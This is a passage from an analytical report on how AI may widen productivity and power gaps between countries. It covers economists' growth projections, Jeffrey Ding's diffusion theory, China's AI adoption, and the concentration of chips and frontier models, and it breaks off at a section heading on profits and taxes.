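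The 23% is probably Acemoglu's weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision systems, which often cost a firm more than they would save, whereas a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month. The same study put the share at about 80% if costs fell far enough, and putting 80% into Acemoglu's formula raises his 0.66% to about 2.3%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed several of Acemoglu's assumptions and got a figure ten times as large as his.

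The OECD's economists differ from Acemoglu on the cost saving too. They apply a 30% saving to the whole cost of a task, because they reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the desk and the computer. *Miracle or Myth* estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) later put the range for the United States at 0.3 to 0.7 points, roughly five to ten times Acemoglu's figure. In 2023, Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI would add 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth. McKinsey expected AI and other automation together to add up to 3.4 points a year to output growth in advanced economies.

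### Why the gains differ between countries

If AI saves the same amount on a given task everywhere, countries' gains from it can differ only with how much of their work is exposed and how many of their firms use it. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimate both in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*. AI could speed up 50% to 80% of tasks in finance, software, publishing and professional services, depending on assumptions about its capabilities. In farming, mining and construction, the range is 10% to 30%. The most exposed industries make up about a quarter of the American economy and 23% of the British one, compared with only around 15% of the German, Italian and Japanese economies.

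The OECD's economists start from the share of firms that now use AI in their core business and project that it will grow along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as earlier technologies did. Their slow case is based on the spread of electricity, their medium case on computers and the internet, and their fast case on mobile phones. By 2034, between 30% and about 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany would use AI in their core business, compared with 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan. AI would then add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan. By comparison, IT added about 1 to 1.5 points a year in the United States during the IT boom.

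The projected gap therefore depends heavily on where each country stands today, which surveys measure badly. It also depends on when the projection ends. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of firms use AI in one country and 5% in another, and that both follow the same S-curve. After ten years the shares might be 69% and 51%, widening the gap from 5 points to 18. After twenty years they would be 98% and 96%. A ten-year projection can end when the gap is near its widest. Under task accounting, though, the lagging country has no permanent disadvantage, because each task yields its saving only once.

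The IMF study *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025) applied Acemoglu's method to 31 countries. Using his assumptions, it estimated a gain of nearly 0.8% for Europe, against about 0.7% for the United States. By this estimate, Europe's mix of industries does not put it at a disadvantage. The study then assumed that AI can help with more tasks, lowered the share of those tasks on which using it is cost-effective from 23% to an average of 18%, and let that share vary with wages. With these changes, it estimated a gain of 1.1% in total factor productivity over five years, or about 0.2 points a year.

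This is almost 60% more than Acemoglu's figure for the United States, but Europe will not necessarily gain more, because the higher estimate of what AI can do would raise the American figure too. The formula also does not specify how long the gain will take. Acemoglu spreads his over ten years, while the IMF's economists chose five because they expect AI's abilities and use to change over a longer period.

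AI is more likely to be worth its price where wages are high. Suppose an AI tool costs $100 a month and saves an office worker ten hours. The employer gains $200 if the worker earns $30 an hour, but loses $20 if the worker earns $8. In the IMF's regressions, wages predicted firms' use of AI better than capital costs, digitalisation or workers' skills did. High-wage countries also tend to have more finance and other office work, so the projected gain is 2% in Luxembourg and less than a quarter of that in Romania. But well-managed firms also pay more, so the link between wages and AI use may partly reflect the management differences found in the surveys of AI use.

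Misch and colleagues also estimated the effect of regulation. They assumed that occupational licensing rules, the EU's AI Act and data privacy laws each halve the AI exposure of the work they affect. Together these would reduce Europe's gain by over 30%. They acknowledge that the halving is a guess, so the comparison between the rules is more useful than the total. The old licensing rules would reduce the gain by about as much as the AI Act, around 15% each, and privacy laws would reduce it by 10%. Losing a third of a 1.1% gain over five years would also be small compared with the existing gap with the United States.

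They ran 44 scenarios. The middle half of the results for Luxembourg ranges from 0.8% to 2.95%, and one scenario gives Norway 5.1%. *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*, by the same economists, describes these as one-off gains and predicts much larger ones in the long run if AI speeds up research and creates new industries, two effects that task accounting leaves out.

### AI as a way of making intangibles

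Bontadini and colleagues, who include Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio, the economists behind many of the comparisons of intangible investment, try to bring part of this in. They divide the economy into a sector that produces intangible capital and a sector that uses it. Much of the first sector sits inside ordinary firms, in their design, marketing and software departments. AI makes the first sector more productive, and the second benefits as intangibles become cheaper and firms use more of them. In the long run:

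extra growth in output per hour = w × a + (w ÷ s) × a

Here w is the share of intangible production in the economy, s is labour's share of income (0.6), and a is how much more AI raises productivity growth in making intangibles than in making everything else. The first term is the direct gain from producing intangibles more efficiently. The second is the gain from using more of them. It assumes that the share of income earned by intangible capital equals the share of output spent on producing it, which is roughly true of software.

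For the United States, Bontadini and colleagues set w at 0.15 and a at 2.5 points a year. The direct gain is 0.375 points and the gain from use 0.625, which makes 1 point a year. For Europe they set w at 0.10 and a at 1 point, and the total is about 0.27, which they round to 0.3. Changing one European assumption at a time shows which of them matters more:

| | Share of intangibles (w) | AI's boost to making them (a) | Extra growth, points a year |
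|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.15 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Europe | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| Europe with the American share | 0.15 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Europe with the American boost | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.67 |

Most of the gap comes from AI's estimated boost to productivity, and little from the size of the intangible sector alone. The evidence for that boost is thin on both sides of the Atlantic. In the American software industries, total factor productivity grew 2.1 points a year faster than in business as a whole between 2012 and 2017, and 4.7 points faster between 2017 and 2024. The four economists attribute the whole 2.6-point increase to AI, although ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. They then apply that figure to all intangibles, including advertising and staff training, where productivity is much harder to observe. As support, they cite a fall in the price of intangibles of 2.5 points a year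 relative to other output in 2019–22, but that reflects the sector's whole advantage in productivity growth, including any it had before AI.

The European figure of 1 point rests on even less evidence. The European data stop in 2019. In the early 2010s, total factor productivity in the EU's software industries grew by 0.5% a year, against 2.2% in the United States, and EU growth slowed afterwards. From this, Bontadini and colleagues infer that Europe's boost from AI will be smaller too. They may well be right, but the 0.7-point gap then depends on the assumption that Europe's past weakness will repeat, so it isn't independent evidence that it will.

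In the formula, Europe's gain from using intangibles also depends on how well Europe makes them. But much of what AI improves is software, which Europeans can buy from Americans. If Europe made no intangibles but could import them at prices that fell as fast as American ones, it would lose the direct gain and keep the gain from use. That gain would be 0.10 ÷ 0.6 × 2.5, or 0.42 points a year, compared with 0.27 in the central estimate. However, firms have to do their own reorganisation, and European firms could also buy American software in the 1990s but didn't get the same results from it as American firms.

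Their reason for expecting more from AI than from earlier technologies is more persuasive. A technology adds little to national growth while the industry that produces it is tiny. Steam engines improved quickly after the 1760s, but steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1800, and steam engine production took about a century to reach 4% of output. Software production is already about that large in some countries, so improvements in it affect national growth much sooner.

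### What 0.7 points a year would do

A difference of 0.7 points a year would raise American output per hour by 7% relative to Europe's over ten years (1.007^10 = 1.072) and by 15% over twenty (1.007^20 = 1.150). By van Ark's figures, an hour of work in the United States produced 26% more than one in the euro area in 2025. If nothing else changed, that lead would grow to about 35% in 2035 and 45% in 2045.

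By comparison, the widely quoted productivity rises of 85% and 29% between 1995 and 2025 imply growth of 2.1% a year in the United States and 0.9% in the euro area, a difference of 1.2 points. The more comparable whole-economy figures imply a difference of just under 0.7 points. AI alone would then open a gap about as fast as all causes combined did in those decades.

That does not justify adding the projected 0.7 to the old trend. The OECD's economists warn against adding their own estimates to existing growth forecasts, which already assume some technical progress, and the same caution applies here. The twenty-year figure also assumes that AI raises growth permanently, as the formula for intangibles does. If AI instead brings a one-off saving on each task, as in task accounting, the gap will widen for a while and then narrow as Europe catches up. Gordon and Sayed concluded that IT's contribution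 in the United States was a one-off rise, but Europe did not catch up afterwards.

The projections measure different things, so their levels are not directly comparable. Rough yearly equivalents are:

| Projection | Measure | Higher, points a year | Lower, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity, ten years | United States: under 0.07 | |
| Misch and colleagues | Total factor productivity, five years | Luxembourg: 0.4 | Romania: under 0.1 |
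| Filippucci and colleagues, G7 | Labour productivity, ten years | United States and Britain: 0.4–1.3 | Italy and Japan: 0.2–0.8 |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Output per hour, long run | United States: 1.0 | Europe: 0.3 |

### Poorer countries

Most of these studies cover rich economies. Acemoglu expects similar effects in other industrial countries but says the consequences for the developing world are much harder to work out. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) has the widest coverage, with projections for members of the OECD and the G20, which includes India, Indonesia and Brazil. In its central case, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to real income per head over ten years, depending on the country. The United States, Switzerland, Britain, Israel and South Korea are among the countries near the top. Richer countries gain more, so the income gap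 between countries widens. The model includes 76 economies, but the figures for those outside the OECD and the G20 are too rough to publish, so the study gives no results for most of the world's poorest countries.

Task accounting yields a small gain for poor countries because fewer of their people work in offices and their lower wages make AI less worth buying. Misch and colleagues find this pattern even within Europe and warn that AI could slow the rate at which its poorer countries catch up with richer ones. They also cite a global study by Eugenio Cerutti and others at the IMF that found much larger gains in richer countries.

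Trade spreads some of the gains from AI to other countries. When American firms use AI to produce software or financial services more cheaply, their foreign customers pay less. Filippucci and colleagues calculate that such gains from abroad make up as much as half of the benefit in the OECD's Latin American and central and eastern European members. They also calculate what would happen to a country that never adopted AI while all the others did. Its imports would become cheaper, but so would its competitors' exports. If it sold accounting services, for example, the world price of accounting would fall while its own costs would not. The lost export income would cancel much of the gain from cheaper imports.

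Firms may also learn to use AI by buying from heavy users of it. If this effect is strong, it could triple the gains in some Latin American countries and add 30% to 40% to the gains in several central and eastern European ones. But these estimates assume an effect substantially stronger than researchers have found for earlier innovations, and the extra gain is small in other countries. The calculation also leaves out a risk for countries that handle calls and paperwork for foreign companies, since AI may let those companies bring the work home.

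### What economists expect, and how forecasts have done

None of the formulas allows for an AI much more capable than today's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the forecasts of 69 economists who could take one into account. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered only the American economy. On average, the economists put the chance of moderate progress by 2030, in which AI can complete coding jobs that would take a person five days, at 47%. They put the chance of rapid progress, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, at 14%.

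The economists still forecast growth in total output of only about 2.5% a year. In the rapid case the median forecast was 3.5%, a rate the United States last sustained for a decade in 1992–2001. The extra percentage point would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. Output per worker would grow by more than this suggests, because the economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050. They were very unsure of the rapid case, with a typical range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050. Those who expected little effect from AI pointed to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, an ageing population, and shortages of chips and power.

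Forecasts of AI's abilities and use have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. In late 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, but it appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, a writer on AI who had been more optimistic than most, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

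This casts doubt on the inputs to task accounting. Eloundou's ratings are based on what language models could do in 2023, and even the OECD's "expanded" version only adds software built around those models. Neither accounts for agents that carry out a whole day's work. Acemoglu left out AI's effect on science because he thought large advances unlikely within ten years. That judgement also looks weaker now, although a new theorem is a long way from a new product. The assumed cost savings, however, may be too high, since firms have so far turned gains on single tasks into much smaller gains in finished work.

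Most cautious forecasters, and Todd, expected that AI would not have large effects on output or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Economists say a capable technology can take decades to change national statistics. That is consistent with AI becoming more capable without yet having large economic effects, but the evidence so far is also consistent with effects that stay small.

If the projections underestimate AI's effect, they probably underestimate the gap between countries too, because the formulas multiply. If AI did twice as much for the production of intangibles in both the United States and Europe, Bontadini and colleagues' figures would become 2 points a year for the United States and 0.5 for Europe, and the gap would double to about 1.5.

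## Historical cases: how the spread of technology changed the balance of power

An extra percentage point of growth a year, sustained for a generation, can change which country is strongest as well as which is richest. Such growth gaps opened in the ages of steam, electricity and computing, and scholars disagree about what caused them. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic leadership went to the countries that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through their economies, even when they had not invented it or did not lead the most celebrated new industry of the time.

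### One new industry or the whole economy

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which a review in the IMF's magazine (2024) associates with historians such as Paul Kennedy. In this theory, a new technology creates a fast-growing industry, and the first country to build that industry captures most of the profits and exports. That country then outgrows its rivals and can use the money to gain influence and arms. On a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding gave the usual examples of British cotton, German chemicals and Japanese consumer electronics.

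Ding objects that a single industry, however fast it grows, is usually too small to drive the growth of a national economy. The first wave of IT supports his argument, since services that used computers contributed more to the American lead over Europe than hardware makers did.

The theories also differ on when a country gains most. In the leading-sector theory, the gains come early, while the pioneer still has little competition. Ding argues that the gains from a general-purpose technology come late, often after four or five decades, because each industry has to reorganise around it. A government that accepts the leading-sector theory will therefore fund star researchers and guard their discoveries, while one that accepts Ding's will train large numbers of ordinary engineers.

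### Britain, the United States and Japan

Ding credits Britain's lead over France and the Netherlands in the First Industrial Revolution to the gradual spread of iron machinery through many trades, rather than to cotton, the spectacular new industry of the time. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Schneider, he put more weight on the average technical ability of Britain's machinists and early mechanical engineers than on famous inventors such as James Watt. Many of these workers learned at evening lectures held by mechanics' institutes.

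Between about 1870 and 1914, Germany led the world in chemicals and had many of the best laboratories, but the United States overtook Britain in output per person. Ding attributes this to interchangeable manufacturing, in which machine tools cut parts so precisely that each part fits any copy of the product. American firms used the method to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. Universities funded by federal land grants trained mechanical engineers across the country, while Germany's strength was concentrated in its top institutions.

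The third case is Japan, which by the 1980s dominated consumer electronics and made key semiconductor components. Americans told pollsters late in the decade that they feared Japan more than the Soviet Union. Japan reached about 90% of the American level of total factor productivity, then stalled in the 1990s as computers spread faster through American firms. Ding attributes this to a shortage of software engineers in Japan. The country built a handful of excellent centres, but its centralised universities were slow to add computer science courses. The United States also drew on foreign students and immigrants.

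Japan is the most useful of the three cases because the two theories predict different outcomes. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) that Japan should have overtaken the United States if leading sectors were decisive. Britain and the United States had leading industries of their own, so it is harder to tell which theory explains their success.

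David Kang, another contributor, argues more simply that Japan had too few people. He also blames a political system that avoided reform for decades. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also played a part. On population, he replies that power depends on both size and efficiency, and that Japan in the early 1990s had 85% of America's output per person and 71% of its total output.

The 85% and 71% figures for Japan cannot be on the same basis. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of American output per person implies a little over 40% of total output. The 71% figure uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was very strong. This matters because Ding then says that China, with about 65% of American output, has further to go than Japan had. At purchasing power parity, China's economy is already larger than America's, though its output per person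 is far lower. On that basis, China looks much closer to Japan's peak than Ding suggests.

The supply of engineers also can't fully explain the productivity gap, because American-owned firms in Britain did better with IT than other foreign-owned firms that hired from the same workforce. Ding may well be right that a broad supply of engineers is necessary, but within Europe good management seems to have been scarcer.

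### Whether China invents better than it spreads

Ding's best-known application of the theory is to China. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), his testimony to a US Senate committee, describes a "diffusion deficit", meaning that a country is good at inventing but much worse at spreading inventions. Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation, close to the United States' 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, compared with 26.9 for the United States.

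He added that more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. He also found that 159 universities in the United States and 29 in China had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference.

These figures were already a few years old in 2023, and all predate ChatGPT. Ding sorted the indicators into groups himself, so another researcher might get a smaller gap. The count of universities seems a poor test of his theory, because publishing at a top conference is a better sign of research strength than of how many ordinary engineers a university trains.

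Ding's testimony repeated a claim he had made with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, that China trailed its competitors in large language models by years, not months. That claim has aged badly. By March 2026 Chinese laboratories had narrowed the gap, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper from a US congressional commission on China. Most of them publish their models for anyone to adapt, and developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. The commission's job is to look for risks from China, so its staff have some reason to stress Chinese strength. But if Chinese AI is better than Ding thought, how well China uses it matters even more.

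The government has made that use a national goal. "AI Plus", a programme to put AI into every sector, first appeared in the 2024 annual government report (East Asian Institute, 2026). In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a full plan, which aims for a "penetration rate" of AI devices and agents above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

*China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, explains that such plans contain few binding instructions. Beijing names a priority, and local officials who want promotion compete to serve it with subsidies, pilot projects and purchases, while private investors fund the same areas. Much of the spending is wasteful, but Sheehan thinks it sped up the spread of internet services after 2015 and of AI start-ups after 2017.

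He doubts it will work as well this time. Government revenue has fallen from about 25% of national output in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from a peak of roughly $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Fitting AI into the work of a factory or company is also much harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app. Still, he rejects Ding's broader thesis, because he thinks China has spread technology very well over the past twenty years.

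China's planning agency says AI penetration in key industries is above 80%, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), which would beat the 70% target for 2027 a year early. Sheehan had called the targets borderline impossible and too vague to measure, because the people he asked could not agree on whether the 70% covered six priority areas or the whole economy. The most likely explanation for the reported success is that the official figure uses a generous definition.

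China's figures for ordinary users are firmer but conflict with foreign estimates. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that more than half the population used generative AI by June 2026. Microsoft's estimate for 2025, quoted by The Wire China (2026), was 16.3%. Use grew between the two dates, and Microsoft's method may also miss many people who use Chinese apps. Among the Chinese users, 76% asked AI to answer questions, which reveals little about how firms use it.

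After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a much-praised model in early 2025, 72 provincial and city governments reportedly deployed it within weeks. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, from Ding's newsletter ChinAI, draws on reporting by the Chinese outlet Leiphone and describes how state bodies mostly bought a computer with the model already installed, often so they could announce that they had it. Inquiries fell from hundreds a day to around ten, and only one of the suppliers Leiphone asked had a repeat customer, a research institute that bought two more machines.

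Private firms have had trouble too. Wang (2026) writes in a state newspaper article, *Distinct Chinese pathway for AI growth highlighted*, that many struggle to turn pilot projects into measurable gains. The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) found uneven results among just over 100 executives in mainland China and Hong Kong. These problems are not unique to China, since most companies in McKinsey's international survey saw no effect on profit.

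The strongest case against Ding concerns factories. The Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* summarises Chen's research with Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School on how China spreads AI through manufacturing. Local governments invest in firms that apply AI, large manufacturers such as the carmaker BYD agree to try those firms' robots, and suppliers are nearby. The same arrangements gave China its dominance in solar panels and electric cars. Several makers of humanoid robots have now produced more than 1,000 units each. But Chen says that the robots' hands are still clumsy and that models trained on text cannot yet guide them safely through a complex factory, so China's success with these robots is still a forecast.

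Ding's claim therefore seems right about business software and cloud services, and doubtful about manufacturing and consumer apps, two areas where China has often moved fast. None of these sources compares Chinese and American firms' answers to the same question. The size of any deficit also depends on where AI turns out to be most valuable. If that is in offices, China's weakness in business software will be a serious disadvantage. The government evidently hopes to correct this weakness. *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) describes a plan to bring AI coding tools to more than 20,000 major software firms by 2028.

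### The White House and a second Great Divergence

Historians use "Great Divergence" for the period when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Before then, both groups had grown at a similar slow rate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second one. The council compares countries on investment, performance and adoption, and finds the United States first on most measures, China second and the EU third, but it does not quite answer the question.

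The council's evidence is mostly about building AI. In 2024, American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment and Chinese companies $9 billion. The United States had 154 of the world's 331 large AI systems that year, and about 74% of the computing capacity in a set of large clusters that covers only 10% to 20% of the world total, according to a note to the chart. The investment figures exclude government money, which the council estimates at $56 billion for China in 2025. Adding it would cut the American lead from twelve to one to less than two to one, but that comparison mixes different years and leaves out American public spending.

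The American lead mostly disappears in the use of AI. The United States accounts for 19% of ChatGPT's traffic, and Israel and Singapore use Anthropic's Claude most per person. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all generative AI use in 2024. Leading-sector theory would make the investment figures decisive, but Ding's theory gives more weight to use, where the contest looks much more even. The analogy fits the poorest countries best, because low-income economies made up less than 1% of use.

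Some of the council's reasoning is weak. It says that the lowest forecasts of AI's effect seem to be ruled out because AI investment was raising American output at an annual rate of 1.3% in early 2025. But spending on building data centres is different from the later gains that Acemoglu and others forecast. The council also finds it unsurprising that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown faster than the G7 since late 2022. The partnership dates from 2025, so it cannot have caused that growth, and its members include fast-growing states such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

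The council advises the president, and its report quotes him promising that America will win the AI race. The final section, on his policies, is titled "The Trump Revolution". The council therefore has a reason to choose measures on which the United States leads, though this does not make the data wrong, since most of them come from independent groups such as Epoch AI and Stanford University. The council also sets aside AGI, the case in which a permanent divergence would be most plausible.

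### How armed forces take up a technology

Economic leadership and military strength are different things, and productivity plays little part in the main theory of how military inventions spread. That theory is adoption-capacity theory, which Michael Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). It holds that a country's ability to use an innovation depends on the innovation's cost and on how much the armed forces must reorganise. Expensive innovations favour states that are already rich. Innovations that require new careers, training and command structures favour organisations that can change, which may be newcomers with fewer traditions to defend.

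Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, so few navies have mastered them. Reorganisation can be the harder part, as it was when the US Navy adopted radio. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw that orders from shore would reduce their authority at sea.

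In 2018 Horowitz suggested that AI might narrow military gaps. If private companies drive its progress and armies can use much the same algorithms, the technology should spread quickly and leading countries should find it hard to stay ahead. But he added that this might not happen if the most important military uses come only from military research, or if computing costs exclude all but the richest countries.

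Ding and Allan Dafoe use the case of electricity to argue against the idea of levelling. They call the change it brought a general-purpose military transformation. Its effects come from many uses at once, include greater industrial output as well as better weapons, and take decades to arrive.

Electricity changed military power through both new equipment and mass production. Armies and navies got searchlights, telephones, radio, and a system that let one officer aim and fire all of a ship's guns together, rather than the death rays inventors had imagined in the 1880s and 1890s. Half the British battle fleet had the gun-firing system by 1914. Electric motors rose from under 5% of installed power in American factories in 1899 to 55% in 1919, which made mass production of weapons possible. Britain had 154 aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end.

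Ding and Dafoe's main test compares Britain with Russia. The Russian armed forces were enthusiastic about electricity. They trained scientists, sponsored research, bought more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country, and jammed Japanese radio signals as early as 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign suppliers for vital parts. In 1914, one of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Ding and Dafoe conclude that an army cannot make full use of a general-purpose technology unless the civilian economy around it has plenty of people and firms that understand it.

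Russia was poorer than Britain in most ways, so its failure might have had nothing to do with electricity in particular. To check, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, a narrow technology of the same period. Russia had 18 of them before the war, and the best were as good as any foreign ones, which suggests that it could handle new weapons that needed only a small group of specialists. The comparison is clever but provides limited evidence, because it rests on a single pair of countries and because Russian submarines suffered from the same dependence on German engines as the rest of the country's electrical equipment.

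The argument implies that a country could field an impressive AI weapon and still gain little overall. Ding and Dafoe expect more from many small improvements in logistics, intelligence, communications and manufacturing. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effect would not arrive until about the 2050s. It will probably come sooner. Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that newer technologies have produced benefits faster, and generative AI has spread quickly since ChatGPT appeared, though widespread use is only the first step.

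ChinAI mentions reports that China's armed forces were among the early users of DeepSeek in 2025, and that military buyers got it as civilian agencies did, already installed on a machine. A commercial model reached an army within weeks or months, as Horowitz's argument about levelling would predict. Buying a machine is easy, though, and civilian agencies had often bought theirs mainly for show. The reports do not show whether any unit changed its training or its chain of command, which is the central question in Horowitz's theory.

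### From output to power

Over long periods, richer and more productive states tend to fight better. Michael Beckley, whom Ding and Dafoe cite, studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that economic development was associated with military effectiveness. But a lead in productivity only partly turns into power, because governments choose how much of their country's output to spend on it.

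A country can offset a modest growth gap by spending a slightly larger share of its output on defence. Suppose two countries each produce 100 a year and spend 3% of it on defence. If one grows 0.7 percentage points a year faster for ten years, the gap in Bontadini and colleagues' projections, it will produce 107 for every 100 its rival produces. At 3%, its defence budget will be 3.21 for every 3 its rival spends. The rival can match it by raising its share to 3.21%, a smaller change than many governments make in a few years. Growth decides the contest only if the gap lasts for decades or is much larger.

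Japan chose not to convert much of its economic strength into military power, although Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, warned in the 1980s that it eventually would. Kang notes that even under Shinzo Abe, a prime minister with a reputation for toughness on China, Japan did not greatly raise its defence spending. A populous state may have less economic strength to convert than its total output suggests, because it has to spend more on welfare and domestic security. Ding also makes this argument in response to Kang's point about China's size.

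Converting civilian strength into military power also takes time, even for a willing government. The skilled people usually work in private companies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, complained in 1896 that sailors who became good at electrical work kept leaving for civilian jobs. In a long war, a state can redirect whole industries, as the United States did when it built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, but in a short war it fights with what it already has. Ding told the Senate that his argument about diffusion applies less to military power than to economic growth, and that counting breakthroughs may be the right approach for military power.

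### What a few cases can establish

Japan's failure to overtake the United States is good evidence that dominating a new industry does not guarantee economic leadership, because a single clear case can disprove a rule. Germany's experience before 1914 also supports this conclusion. However, we cannot use three industrial revolutions to work out how much diffusion matters compared with population, war, trade or economic policy, because all of them changed at once. Ding also tested whether software training goes with the spread of computers in a larger group of countries, but that test does not cover the last step in his argument, from computers to national power.

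Ding's theory risks identifying the decisive technology only in hindsight. For 1870–1914, Ding credits interchangeable manufacturing. Electricity is the more usual example, but its benefits came only in the 1920s, too late to explain how the United States overtook Britain. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is of limited use for the present unless someone can identify such technologies in advance. Ding replies that economists can now do this to some extent, for example by counting the fields of invention whose patents mention a technology. Wei and Solingen make a similar objection about training, which is that Ding tends to judge a system effective because the technology then spread. He concedes that he has specified what an effective system must do but not what it looks like.

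Machine tools, electric motors and computers all needed large numbers of people who could adapt them to each workplace, which is why Ding puts so much weight on engineers. AI may need fewer such people, and Wei and Solingen ask whether it could drive its own diffusion. If agents can do much of the adapting, a country with few engineers could catch up faster than any such country did before, provided it has access to the agents.

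## Who controls frontier models, chips and data centres

In the 1990s a French firm could buy the same computer as its American rival, and the machine kept working whatever the US government decided afterwards. The best AI models run in data centres that the developer owns or rents, and customers use them over the internet, so the developer or its government can refuse or cut off a customer at any time. AI agents can help a country with few engineers catch up only as long as someone agrees to supply them.

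### Where the chips are and who owns them

Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. The United States received 72% of the compute added worldwide since 2022 and China about 10%, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch estimated these shares mainly from customs records, which is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report). The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but many are less powerful types.

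Those figures count where the chips ended up. Others count who owns them:

| Measure | What it counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added since 2022 | Location | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Newly added compute | Location | First half of 2026 | 78% | |
| Large clusters of chips | Location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Compute owned by companies | Ownership | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | just over 5% |

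The five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, had a combined share of 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Other American companies also own chips, so the total American share is higher.

China's share by ownership is lower than its share by location partly because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the smuggled chips would be about 4% of it, enough to raise China's share from 5% to 9%. But the true number of smuggled chips could be less than half the estimate or more than double it.

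Neither location nor ownership shows who uses the chips. Epoch AI notes that most developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, do not own the chips they use. If a Chinese company rents American-owned chips in Malaysia, those chips count towards Malaysia's share by location and America's by ownership. Even so, commentators often treat location as control. *The AI Weekly* (2026), published by the Japanese bank MUFG, reported that the United States "controls" about 75% of frontier compute, China 15% and the EU less than 5%. These look like Epoch's older figures for where the clusters were located.

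The location of the machines determines whose electricity they use and whose police could enter the building, while ownership determines whose managers decide what runs on them. Liu and Turobov (2026) make the same distinction for the whole supply chain in *AI supply chain country report*. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they recorded, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its own companies and four on its territory, including chip packaging and testing. Liu and Turobov warn that neither ownership nor location by itself gives a government control.

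Frontier models are even more concentrated than chips. American and Chinese developers account for nearly all the compute used to train them, according to Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch data up to August 2026. The writer Dan Wang says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American developers lead Chinese ones by six to nine months.

The twelve-to-one American lead over China in private AI investment in 2024 is measured by where the companies receiving the money are based, so a Saudi fund that buys shares in a Californian developer adds to the American total. British companies attracted only $4.5 billion that year, about half the Chinese total. Spending has grown rapidly since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of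 2026. That is about as much as private investors put into all Chinese AI companies in 2024, though the comparison is loose because some of Anthropic's spending is the everyday cost of serving customers.

### Profits and taxes

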